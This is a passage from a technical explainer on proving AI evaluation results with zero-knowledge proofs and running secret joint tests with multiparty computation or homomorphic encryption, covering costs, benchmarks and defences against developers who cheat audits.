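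The networks were tiny, however. According to Franzese and colleagues, FairProof delays each customer by about four minutes for a network with 130 weights. OATH delays customers by only 0.23 seconds because it postpones the proofs until the audit. But OATH checks fairness between groups, so a particular customer could not learn from it whether a different sex or race would have changed the decision.

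*FairZK* (2025) describes a method that needs no test cases. It calculates limits on a model's unfairness from the weights and some summary information about the inputs. This took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. Because there are no test cases, a developer can't tune the model to them, but the method also doesn't measure how the model treated real people.

Some questions are about the training data, which an auditor cannot learn from a test score. In ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer commits to the data before training, then proves that each training step was correct and publishes a fingerprint of the final weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

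The researchers tried this on image classifiers and a film recommender:

- To find out whether a recommender was suppressing an item, they estimated its rank from a random sample. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Five times the precision takes about 25 times as many samples.
- Checking 1,020 training images of flowers for copies of someone else's work cost $108, and checking them for demographic imbalance cost the same.
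- Measuring how different inputs or settings would have changed the recommendations cost $8,456, because they had to train the model twice and prove both runs.

ZKAudit is slow because it has to prove training. At the highest precision, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds, and real training takes many steps. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture and cannot prevent someone from planting harmful examples in the data before the developer commits to it.

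### Fixing the model before choosing the questions

A developer who knows the questions in advance can get a valid proof of a misleading score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which the developer forges training data so that a model honestly trained on it will do well on the audit questions and badly on others. One such model scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. The model does get the score that the proof certifies, so the attack doesn't break any cryptography.

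Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. One was zkCNN, whose paper suggests using public test data but leaves the exact procedure open. They rated FairProof and OATH as resistant. FairProof certifies the decision on each customer's own data, and OATH tests the model on real applications. For other audits, they require test data independent of both the model and its training data.

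*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, applies this rule to language models by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer computes the result and proves that it came from the committed weights.

This order keeps the developer from tuning the model to the texts. The developer also doesn't have to prove any part of the training, which would be impractical for a large model. Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights.

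The usual measure in zkLLMPoT is the loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to each token in a text. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss (the negative logarithm of 0.9), and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The auditor can compare the losses for texts about two groups of people, or look for an unusually low loss on one text, which suggests that the model has memorised it. For a safety check, the auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to a set of refusals.

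A model can have a better (lower) average loss than another model but a worse test score. A model that gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.51 gets every question right, with an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions in ten and 0.40 on the rest gets only 90% right, but its average loss is 0.10. In the running example, the inspector would therefore need a proof of the number of correct answers. Similarly, a model may assign a fairly high probability to a refusal written by the auditor and still not refuse when it writes its own reply.

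For a text of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The researchers estimated these figures by timing the main operations separately on artificial data and adding up the times. They did not time a complete audit of a trained model.

### Answers that are hard to mark

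Multiple-choice questions suit these proofs because the answer is one token and marking it takes a single comparison. Free-text answers are harder because the model writes many tokens and can phrase a correct answer in many ways. "Four", "4" and "The answer is 4" may all deserve a point, but a proof needs a marking rule, fixed in advance, that covers every case.

The rule also has to fix any random choices. A developer who could choose the random numbers after seeing the questions could rerun the model until it happened to answer correctly, then prove only that run. When a provider answers a customer, OATH prevents this by using jointly generated random numbers.

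Many evaluations use a second language model to grade free-text answers. To prove such a score, the developer would have to prove the grader's computation as well as the tested model's. The statement being proved would also have to fix the grader's weights and instructions, or the developer could substitute a more lenient grader. Even a correct proof would show only that the agreed grader awarded the point, and the grader could have misjudged the answer.

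The usual way to mark an answer to a programming test is to run the program and see whether it passes a set of test cases. With a plain bundle, the inspector can do this on an ordinary computer. South and colleagues took this approach with nanoGPT, proving the tokens it wrote for a sample of problems from HumanEval, a programming test. If the program has to stay secret, the developer must also prove that the tokens belong together in the right order and that the program produced the required output.

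Running a program inside a proof is slow. *ZEE200* (Jo, Kolesnikov and Yang, 2026) describes a zero-knowledge processor that runs 200,000 steps a second. An ordinary processor runs about 3 billion, so tests that take one second on an ordinary processor would take roughly four hours on the zero-knowledge one.

### Agents and their tools

An AI agent works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search or a program that runs code. Proving the model's calculations is not enough here, because a dishonest provider could invent a search result and give it to the genuine model.

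Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe zkAgent, which they call the first system to prove an entire agent run. The proof covers everything the model does, from reading the first token to choosing the last. Each tool result has its own proof, either a zkTLS proof that a particular web server sent the data over an encrypted connection or a zkVM proof that a program ran correctly. Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves the model's part in a single pass over the finished transcript.

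Proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript took 0.40 seconds per token, and Xia and colleagues report about 0.30 seconds for a later version. For a real run by a coding assistant, the whole proof took just under 100 seconds and checking it took 0.28. Wang and colleagues also designed their rounding so that every honest run has a valid proof. This avoids the leak Song worried about, in which failed proofs gradually reveal information about a secret model.

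*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a chain of proofs, one for each turn of the conversation. But it treats the language model as a remote service and uses zkTLS to show only that a reply came from that service. A provider could switch models and still pass, so an inspector could not link the run to the tested weights.

To score an agent from a proven transcript, an inspector still has to decide whether the agent completed its task, which may mean running its code or judging a report. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a critique of using zero-knowledge proofs for personal assistants, objects that a model can be run correctly and still confidently state something false. This matters little for a multiple-choice test, which is graded against an answer key, but much more for agents, because zkTLS can confirm which website supplied a claim but not whether the claim is accurate.

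### What a fingerprint of secret questions shows

If only a fingerprint of the questions is public, a valid proof shows that the model reached its score on whichever questions have that fingerprint. Nobody can have changed those questions since the fingerprint became public.

But readers can't tell whether the questions were hard, whether the model had trained on them or whether the answer key was right. A developer that wrote its own secret test could collect 500 questions that its model already answered correctly, publish their fingerprint and give a valid proof of a 100% score. South and colleagues suggest adding separate proofs of facts about the list of questions, linked to the same fingerprint. These could show, for example, how many questions carry each subject label, but not whether the questions are good. A regulator or company could also keep a private test as a standard for everyone,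 but readers would then have to trust its choice of questions.

Even a well-chosen secret test becomes less secure after it is used, because the developer then knows all the questions. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to stay secure if it reuses questions that the developer has largely learned, and they recommend drawing new ones each time. An inspector who wants to use the same 500 questions next year would have to hide them from the developer even during the test, which requires a joint computation.

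## What does it cost to prove a language model's answers?

Proving an answer takes far more computing than writing it, but the time needed has fallen quickly. In 2025, Qu and colleagues reported that zkGPT could prove one pass through GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times as fast as ZKML, a general-purpose compiler from 2024. This implies that ZKML needed roughly an hour. In 2026, Gailly and colleagues reported that DeepProve could prove GPT-2's answers at 174 tokens a minute, or about three a second.

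The models also got bigger. In 2024, Sun and colleagues could prove a pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. In August 2026, the Israeli start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion weights, on a single H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of a kind used to run many large AI models. By November, FlashProve had reached about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

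| System | Model | Hardware | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion weights | One A100 GPU | 803 s per pass over 2,048 tokens | 1–3 s | Under 200 KB |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | Server without a GPU | 21.8 s per pass | – | 101 KB |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | Server without a GPU | 174 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Server without a GPU | 86 tokens a minute | 1–3.7 s | 13–18 MB |
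| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second | 17 s | 18.8 MB |

### One pass or a thousand

The zkGPT and zkLLM rows give the time to prove one pass through the model, but an answer usually takes many passes. Xia and colleagues infer from the size of zkGPT's matrices that its input was 32 tokens long, and convert the 21.8 seconds to 0.68 seconds per token. But those are mostly tokens the model reads. Each pass adds only one new token to the text, so proving a 1,000-token answer this way would take 1,000 passes, or about six hours, even if the later passes took no longer than the first.

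At DeepProve's rate, proving the same answer takes less than six minutes, because it proves one pass over the finished text instead of one for each new token.

The 803 seconds for zkLLM also cover a single pass over a text of 2,048 tokens. The prover would still have to check the model's predictions against the tokens to show that the model wrote that text.

### What 500 answers would take

Suppose that each of the 500 answers in the running example is 1,000 tokens long, which makes 500,000 tokens in total. Suppose also that the developer uses one machine, that it works at the published rate throughout, and that the questions are short enough to ignore. The estimates are then:

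- DeepProve, for the 270-million-weight Gemma 3: about 97 hours.
- Attestable, for Gemma 4 31B: about 2.6 hours.
- FlashProve, for Llama 4 Maverick: about 1.3 hours.

The estimate for DeepProve is probably too low. Xia and colleagues ran it on a similar server with texts of 512 tokens and got 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 that its developers report for that length. But DeepProve's timer starts only after the prover has run the rounded model and recorded the intermediate values, and in this test that untimed step took two thirds of the total time. Including it lowers the rate to about 19 tokens a minute and raises the estimate from 97 hours to 18 days.

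FlashProve's developers measured it on requests just long enough for a 1,000-token answer. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which leaves 24 for the question. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it proves requests in batches of 24, each taking a little under four minutes. The 500 requests fill 21 batches, which take just under 80 minutes. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but the developer does this only once.

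The 500 proofs take up about 9.4 GB, and an inspector needs nearly two and a half hours to check them at 17 seconds each, which is longer than they took to make. The verifier spreads each proof over 24 processor threads, but this is only slightly faster than using a single thread, which takes 21 seconds. An inspector with enough memory could presumably check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, and finish in under ten minutes.

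For comparison, writing the answers would take one GPU about a minute. Anthropic's team measured FlashProve against vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load they tested.

### A speed without a published proof system

Attestable's rate is hard to evaluate because outsiders don't know how its proofs work. Three mathematicians founded the company in 2025, and it raised $20 million in its first large funding round, as reported in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. According to the launch announcement, the company had solved a problem considered impossible.

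noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis from August 2026, compares that announcement with the company's technical blog post. The post calls the measurements alpha results. The 53 tokens a second are for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest the system supports, and the rate rises to 77 for four sequences of 4,000 tokens each. The system rounds the matrix multiplications to integers but proves the other operations in floating point. The post does not say how much memory the prover needs.

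Attestable's blog post doesn't name the proof system or analyze its soundness. A prover can always go faster by checking less. For instance, a smaller field makes the arithmetic easier but gives a false proof a better chance of passing. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need something like 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. To check that claim, cryptographers would need to know which field the system uses and how many random tests the verifier makes. As of 12 August, there was also no public software for repeating the measurements. In November, Xia and colleagues still had only the blog post to cite.

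FlashProve is much easier to examine because Anthropic and its academic partners have published the code and a specification of the protocol. The release includes two verifiers, a fast one for everyday use and a slow one written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The team proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

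Nobody has formally verified the prover. This matters more to the developer than to the inspector, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights but cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

### Where the time goes

Most published performance figures come from the people who built the system. Xia and colleagues ran six provers themselves and timed each stage of the work. Four of the provers proved complete tasks, such as a pass over a prompt, a whole answer or one step of further training. The other two proved a single block of a network. Xia and colleagues sorted the time into eight categories, including recording the intermediate values, sumcheck, lookups and commitments. They planned three timed runs of each task after a warm-up, but did fewer for some of the longer tasks.

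For language-model inference, their main result concerns zkLLM and a single layer of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

| Length of text | Time to prove one layer | Compared with running the layer | Largest share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | 341 times as long | Opening commitments, 36% |
| 2,048 tokens | 47.8 s | 249 times as long | Recording intermediate values, 44% |

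Opening a commitment means proving that a value matches it. The first row is based on one run and the second on two.

The ratios depend heavily on the baseline. They imply that running the layer without a proof took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, whereas the GPU could in principle do the arithmetic in a few milliseconds. The overhead would probably be larger if measured against software as well optimised as vLLM, so we can't conclude from the ratios of 249 and 72 that FlashProve's overhead is only about 3.5 times lower.

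The model has 32 layers, so proving a full pass over 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. Sun and colleagues reported about 13 minutes (803 seconds) for a model nearly twice as large. Xia and colleagues used a later version of the code and a slightly different GPU, and they regard their estimate as context rather than a failed replication. They also found that this version doesn't tie the weights to the claim, and a proof still passed after they changed the weights. The timings therefore show how much computation this kind of proof involves, but an inspector could not rely on proofs from this version.

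When the text doubled in length, the proving time rose by only 42%. Part of the work concerns the weights, which stay the same however long the text is. The clearest evidence comes from VeriLoRA, a system for proving a step of further training. For a 7-billion-weight model, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048. Longer texts spread the fixed work over more tokens, but the proving time per token can't keep falling, because attention compares every pair of tokens and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

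The slowest step varies among the six provers. In Expander, which was tested on one block, sumcheck took 80–85% of the time and commitments took very little. In ZKTorch, commitments took 56%. A change that halves one prover's proving time may therefore do almost nothing for another's.

### Why memory runs out first

Some developers can wait for a slow proof, but a prover that runs out of memory produces none. Too little memory stops the prover rather than slowing it down, since moving data never took more than 8% of the proving time in these tests.

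To prove one training step for a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens, VeriLoRA needed 45 GB of GPU memory by its developers' count and 56 GB by an outside measurement. Both figures exceed the memory of a 40 GB GPU, but an 80 GB GPU finished the proof in 327 seconds. DeepProve ran out of memory on the 40 GB GPU while committing to the weights of a much smaller model, with 0.27 billion weights. It ran on the 80 GB GPU, but the host computer's RAM use rose from 60 to 260 GB as the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. DeepProve could not prove a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration tested, partly because of memory and partly because of a software fault.

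Memory runs short because the prover has to record so many intermediate values. Proving a training step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80 GB card only because the prover works on one layer at a time and reuses the memory.

FlashProve similarly keeps the weights in the host computer, which needs about 290 GB of memory, and sends them through the GPU one layer at a time. This lets a single 80 GB GPU handle a model with 400 billion weights. The GPU still limits the batch size, and Razzaq notes that batches of 64 requests are unreliable on it.

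### Why the systems have no ranking

Xia and colleagues list the published performance figures side by side, much as in the first table, but don't rank the systems because the figures come from different models, machines and text lengths. The systems also round differently, work in different finite fields and aim for different levels of security. A system can look fast because it proves less or allows a higher chance of error. The team therefore compares how each prover divides its time and how its resource needs grow, and leaves the question of which is fastest until there are shared benchmarks.

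In one of their own tests, on a single block of a network, they replaced the elliptic-curve commitments with hash-based ones. The proving time fell by about a third, to 9.3 seconds, and the checking time fell from about 6 seconds to 2.4, but the proof grew about sevenfold, to more than 6 MB. They cannot say how much of the difference comes from the commitments themselves, because the switch also required a different finite field.

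Even ratios from a single source need checking. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper cited by noze, puts the overhead of proving a small network at around 1,000 times. But its timings, 0.008 seconds to run the network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, give an overhead of 75 times.

### Doing less work per answer

The easiest way to reduce proving time is to commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. FlashProve's commitment takes 39 minutes and can be reused for about 16 million requests, which matches the limit of 688,127 batches mentioned earlier if each batch has 24 requests. The commitment adds about 50% to the proving time for a single test of 500 questions, but almost nothing for a service that proves millions of answers.

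The prover can also reuse parts of the proof itself. In the system described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, the work needed to check a matrix product is proportional to an + nb, where a is the number of tokens and the weight matrix has n rows and b columns. The prover can make the proof for the weight matrix once and reuse it in later products. With 100 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the nb term accounts for about 98% of the total, so reuse could greatly reduce the work for short texts.

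Batching requests speeds up proving. FlashProve proves 17 tokens a second with one request and 111 with a batch of 24, presumably because the requests share the work of loading the weights. Batching suits evaluations because their proofs aren't needed immediately. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the work, which grows with the number of weights each token uses rather than the total. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, uses 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

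A larger change would be to design the model with the proof in mind. Today's provers usually repeat the whole computation in a finite field, which took 44% of zkLLM's time on the longer text. Xia and colleagues suggest that if the model itself ran on suitable integers, the GPU could produce most of the values for the proof while computing the answer. It isn't clear yet whether such formats keep models accurate enough in training, or how to make different chips give exactly the same results.

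The developer could also prove only a random sample of the answers, which costs less but gives the inspector less certainty.

### More machines and faster ones

The 500 answers are independent, so a developer can divide them among many computers without changing the total amount of computing. With 21 suitably equipped GPUs, each proving one batch, FlashProve would need about four minutes for the whole test.

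A single proof can also be split across several machines. Gailly and colleagues did this with DeepProve, raising its throughput to 1,855 tokens a minute and reducing the memory each machine needed. At that rate, 500,000 tokens would take about four and a half hours. Wang's NanoZK assigns different layers to different computers, but each layer can still be slow to prove. According to noze, NanoZK took 0.9 seconds to prove the attention step at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256, about 200 times as long for a 16-fold increase in width.

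Faster hardware has helped less than the advertised speed-ups suggest. Designers usually accelerate one step and report the speed-up for that step alone. If the step takes 40% of the total time, even eliminating it makes the whole proof only 1.7 times as fast. Chimera, a GPU system, made sumcheck nearly eight times as fast but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then became the bottleneck.

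Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty such designs. Nine mainly speed up two operations that matter most in older proof systems, and none is built around the lookups that language models need in large numbers. Only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional networks for images. Some custom chip designs could produce proofs hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, but on general problems much smaller than a language model. Proof systems have also changed so much within a few years that a chip made for one type could be obsolete before it ships.

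Chips that AI companies already own may be a safer choice. Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, units that multiply matrices of small numbers very quickly, but provers did not use them until recently. TensorZKP, a 2026 system that does finite-field arithmetic on these units, reports a 36-fold gain over a GPU prover that doesn't use them, though that figure does not come from a language model either.

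Software changes don't always save much time when combined. Xia and colleagues made four apparently sensible improvements to zkLLM, but some saved time and others added time, and the total only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

### How far this is from a frontier test

The strongest models now usually write long answers when developers test them. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question, and an agent can use millions in a long task. At 20,000 tokens per answer, the 500 questions come to 10 million tokens. On one H100, these would take about 25 hours at FlashProve's rate and 52 at Attestable's. A company with thousands of GPUs could easily spare the GPU time.

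But neither system, as published, could prove those answers, because they exceed both FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens and Attestable's of 16,000. Gemma 4 31B can handle 256,000 tokens. A developer can't simply split a long answer into pieces, since each token may depend on any earlier one. Longer texts would also slow the prover down, as attention takes up more of the work. The 25 hours are therefore a lower limit for a model that uses about as many weights per token as Llama 4 Maverick. With ten times as many, the proofs would take roughly ten times as long.

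*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by FAR.AI, says that work by ZKTorch developer Bing-Jyue Chen and others has been closing the gap between proving and running a model over the past two years. It describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. FlashProve still needs about a minute for a single request of 1,024 tokens, which is too slow for a conversation. An inspector can wait hours or days for a test result, so for evaluations the limit on length is the more serious obstacle.

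## Can two parties run a test together while each keeps its secrets?

An inspector who wants to hide the questions even from the developer can use secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which the two sides compute the score together. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares and gives one share of each number to the other side. They calculate with the shares and combine their results only at the end to reveal the score.

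### Calculating with shares

Suppose the whole model is a single weight, 7, the question is a single number, 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The developer splits the 7 into two shares. It picks a random number, 60, as the first share and computes the second, 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. It keeps the 60 and sends the 48 to the inspector. The inspector splits the 5 into 90 and 16 in the same way, sends the 90 to the developer and keeps the 16.

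Neither side learns anything from the share it receives. If the weight had been 8, the developer could still have sent 48 and kept 61.

The two sides can add secrets without exchanging messages, because each side adds its own shares. The developer adds 60 and 90 and gets 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The inspector adds 48 and 16 and gets 64. These are shares of the right answer, since 49 + 64 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Multiplying a secret by a number that both sides know also takes no messages, because each side multiplies its own share by that number.

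Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) includes 60 × 16 and 48 × 90, and in each of these the developer knows one number and the inspector knows the other. The usual solution, which dates from 1991, uses a "triple" of numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a × b. Both sides receive shares of all three before the test, but neither knows the numbers themselves. With the triple (3, 4, 12), the steps are:

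1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight. They exchange the results, which add up to 7 − 3 = 4.
2. They do the same with b and the input, and get 5 − 4 = 1.
3. Both sides now know that the weight is a + 4 and the input is b + 1, so the product is c + 4b + a + 4. Each side works out its share of this from its shares of a, b and c. (Only the developer adds the final 4.)
4. The two shares add up to 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

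| Number | Developer's share | Inspector's share | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 20 | 84 | 3 |
| b | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| c | 70 | 43 | 12 |
| Weight × input | 92 | 44 | 35 |

Revealing the 4 and the 1 is harmless because a and b are random. A weight of 10 would also have given 4 if a had been 6. But each triple is safe for only one multiplication. If the developer masked a second weight with the same a, the difference between the two revealed numbers would equal the difference between the two weights.

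The triples don't depend on the weights or the questions, so the parties can prepare them days ahead. A dealer both sides trust can hand them out, or the two sides can produce them together with more cryptography. This preparation can take a lot of work, and published running times sometimes exclude it.

### From one product to a language model

Each output of a network layer is a sum of products, so a layer needs only additions and multiplications. To handle all the products at once, the parties can prepare a triple of whole matrices, exchange one round of messages for the layer and do the rest separately.

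Comparisons take much more work. Running a network often requires checking whether a number is negative, or which token has the highest score. The answer depends on whether the two shares wrap around when added, which neither party can tell from its own share. The parties generally have to convert the number into shared binary digits and compare those, which takes several exchanges of messages. Softmax, the function that turns a row of scores into fractions, requires finding the largest score in the row, computing an exponential for every score, and dividing. Rounding after a multiplication causes similar problems.

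In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and similar networks on hidden data. They note that matrix products take up most of the time when a model runs normally, but functions such as softmax account for most of the overhead under encryption. Most designers have therefore tried to simplify those functions.

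Some recent systems use function secret sharing to make comparisons more efficient. The parties reveal x + r, where x is the secret number and r is a random mask that neither knows. Each party then uses a key prepared in advance to turn x + r into a share of the answer to a question such as "is x below 10?", without exchanging any more messages. The keys take up a lot of space, and each works only once.

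In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) reduced the work by packing all the comparisons for one operation into a single step. Their system ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, the leading earlier system of this type, with keys 20–24% smaller. But they assume by default that the weights are public and only the user's input is secret. An audit of a secret model would also have to secret-share the weights, which their method allows but which adds work to the matrix products.

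### Calculating on encrypted data

The main alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets the developer do the calculation alone. The inspector encrypts the questions and sends them to the developer. The developer can multiply an encrypted 5 by the weight 7 to get an encrypted 35, without learning that the input was 5. Only the inspector can decrypt the result. The weights never leave the developer's computers, whereas in two-party MPC the inspector holds a share of every weight. A thief who stole both parties' shares could reassemble the model.

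Every encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows with each multiplication. After a limited number of multiplications in a row, the developer has to refresh the encryption with a slow procedure called bootstrapping, or the inspector's decrypted result would be meaningless. The usual schemes can only add and multiply, so the developer has to approximate functions such as exponentials with polynomials.

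In *SoK*, a survey of this approach, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) count 20 systems that can run language models on encrypted data, with models of up to 8 billion weights. Earlier surveys had concluded that homomorphic encryption couldn't handle the non-linear functions in modern networks. Encrypted models still run about 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones, and Al Badawi and colleagues consider the approach impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer.

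Only a fifth of the surveyed implementations run a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. If the model is modified, the test score describes the modified version rather than the original. MPC has the same problem. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 14 change the model, 40 approximate it, and only 7 run it exactly. However, Al Badawi and colleagues found that good approximations preserve high accuracy in models up to the size of Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta.

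Many systems combine the two techniques, with homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the functions between them.

### Who might cheat, and who might collude?

Most of these protocols protect only against semi-honest (or passive) parties, which follow the protocol but may try to learn the other side's secrets. A developer with a failing model has a reason to break the protocol. Suppose the true score is 470 and the two sides hold shares that add up to it. If the developer adds 10 to its share before they combine them, the score becomes 480, and a basic protocol would not detect the change.

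Protocols that resist active cheats can attach a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, and the parties hold only shares of both the tag and the key. For example, if the key is 9 and arithmetic is modulo 101, the number 35 has the tag 12, because 35 × 9 = 315, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. A cheat who adds 10 to the number must also add 90 to the tag, but without the key has only a 1 in 101 chance of guessing this correction. Real protocols use a far larger modulus, so a guess is almost certain to fail.

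Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems they examined protect only against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn the other side's secrets, while 4 protect against parties that break the protocol. The papers on the other 3 were unclear. Most of the published speeds therefore come from protocols that would not stop a developer from changing its score.

With three servers, the developer can split the weight 7 into 20, 30 and 58, and give each server a different two of the three shares. No single server can work out the weight, but any two together can. Multiplication no longer needs triples, because the product of two numbers shared this way splits into nine smaller products, and for each one, some server holds both of the shares being multiplied.

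This extra speed requires assuming that no two servers collude. In a test, the developer might run one server, the inspector another and an independent body the third. The independent body could help the inspector recover the weights, or help the developer recover the questions, so both sides have to trust it. In a two-party protocol, each side needs to trust only its own computer, plus any dealer who supplies the triples.

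### Audits of small models

Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFair*, measured how much these choices affect an audit. PrivFair is a software library for checking whether a secret model treats groups of people equally, using test data that the model's owner never sees. In one trial, they used it to audit a network with 1.48 million weights that recognises emotions in faces, on a test set of 56 images.

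The servers first run the network on the shared images to get shares of the predicted emotions. They then compare each prediction with the correct label, still in shares, and get a shared 1 for a match or a shared 0 for a miss. Adding these up gives the accuracy for men, for women and overall. Only the investigator receives the shares of these final figures and can combine them. An inspector could count correct answers out of 500 in the same way, without either side seeing which ones were wrong.

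The time for the same audit depended on the security setting:

| Servers | Protection against passive parties | Protection against active cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.6 hours | 11.9 hours |
| Three, at most one of them corrupt | 30 seconds | 3.3 minutes |

Almost all of this time went into running the network. In the slowest case, the fairness calculation took less than 4 minutes of the 11.9 hours. The encrypted network predicted the same emotions as the ordinary one.

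Protecting against active cheating made the two-server audit about 7 times as slow for the image network and about 70 times as slow for a tiny credit-scoring model with 47 weights, although the credit-scoring audit still took only four minutes. Pentyala and colleagues argue that the strictest setting is practical for audits because nobody needs the result immediately, whereas users of live speech recognition do. This is a good argument when the model is small, because the strictest setting then means only an overnight wait.

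A larger test used EzPC, an open-source system that translates ordinary machine-learning code into MPC protocols. According to Microsoft's *EzPC*, researchers at Stanford University supplied a 7-million-weight model that detects lung diseases in chest X-rays. CARING, a medical imaging research centre, supplied 500 labelled X-rays. The two sides measured the model's accuracy without sharing the weights or the images.

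Each image took 15 minutes on two ordinary cloud computers, about 3,000 times as long as without protection. All 500 took five days and cost less than $100. The images could be processed independently, so enough computers working in parallel could have finished in 15 minutes. Microsoft compares this with the current alternative, a legal data-sharing agreement that can take several months to draft and sign. The trial kept both the model and the test secret before OpenMined's 2026 pilot did, though the pilot involved a far more capable model.

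### Tying the joint test to one model

Even a protocol that resists active cheating accepts whatever inputs the parties choose. A developer could enter the weights of a safer model than the one it sells, follow every step correctly and get an accurate score for the wrong model. The protocol must therefore also check that the developer entered the right weights.

If the developer has already published the fingerprint h, the obvious check is to recompute the fingerprint from the shared weights during the joint calculation and compare it with h. This works, but ordinary fingerprints rely on non-linear operations that MPC computes slowly. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) tested the check with SHA-3, a standard fingerprint function, in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. On a slow network, a single prediction by an image network with only 3.9 million weights took more than 30 hours.

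Their own system, Arc, uses a polynomial commitment, the type of fingerprint described earlier for zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose the model has two weights, 7 and 2. The developer treats them as the polynomial 7X + 2X² and publishes a commitment to it before the test. On the day of the test:

1. The developer enters shares of the weights. It also picks a random mask, say 50, commits to it and enters shares of it.
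2. The parties jointly pick a random point, say X = 3.
3. They compute 50 + 7 × 3 + 2 × 9 = 89 from the shares and reveal the result. This is cheap because it involves only additions and multiplications by public numbers.
4. The developer proves that the committed polynomial plus the committed mask equals 89 at X = 3.

If the developer had entered 8 instead of 7, the shares would have given 92, and the developer could not have proved that the committed polynomial and mask add up to 92. As in sumcheck, cheating goes undetected only if the false polynomial and the true one have the same value at the random point. Without the mask, the revealed number would give the inspector an equation containing the secret weights.

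Arc applies this check from training onwards. After training, the model's owner gets a receipt with commitments to the training data and the model. After a prediction, the customer gets a receipt that also covers the question and the answer. If the customer later asks for an audit, the owners of the data and the model must enter the originals, and the check exposes anyone who enters something else. The customer can then find out, for example, which training data most influenced a decision, or whether a small change in the input would have reversed it.

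The prediction can come from MPC or from an ordinary computer that supplies a zero-knowledge proof. A developer could therefore use zero-knowledge proofs for everyday customers and MPC only for questions that must stay secret.

Lycklama and colleagues also require the audit to identify whoever disrupts it. Otherwise, a developer who expected to fail the audit could stop the calculation and blame the network.

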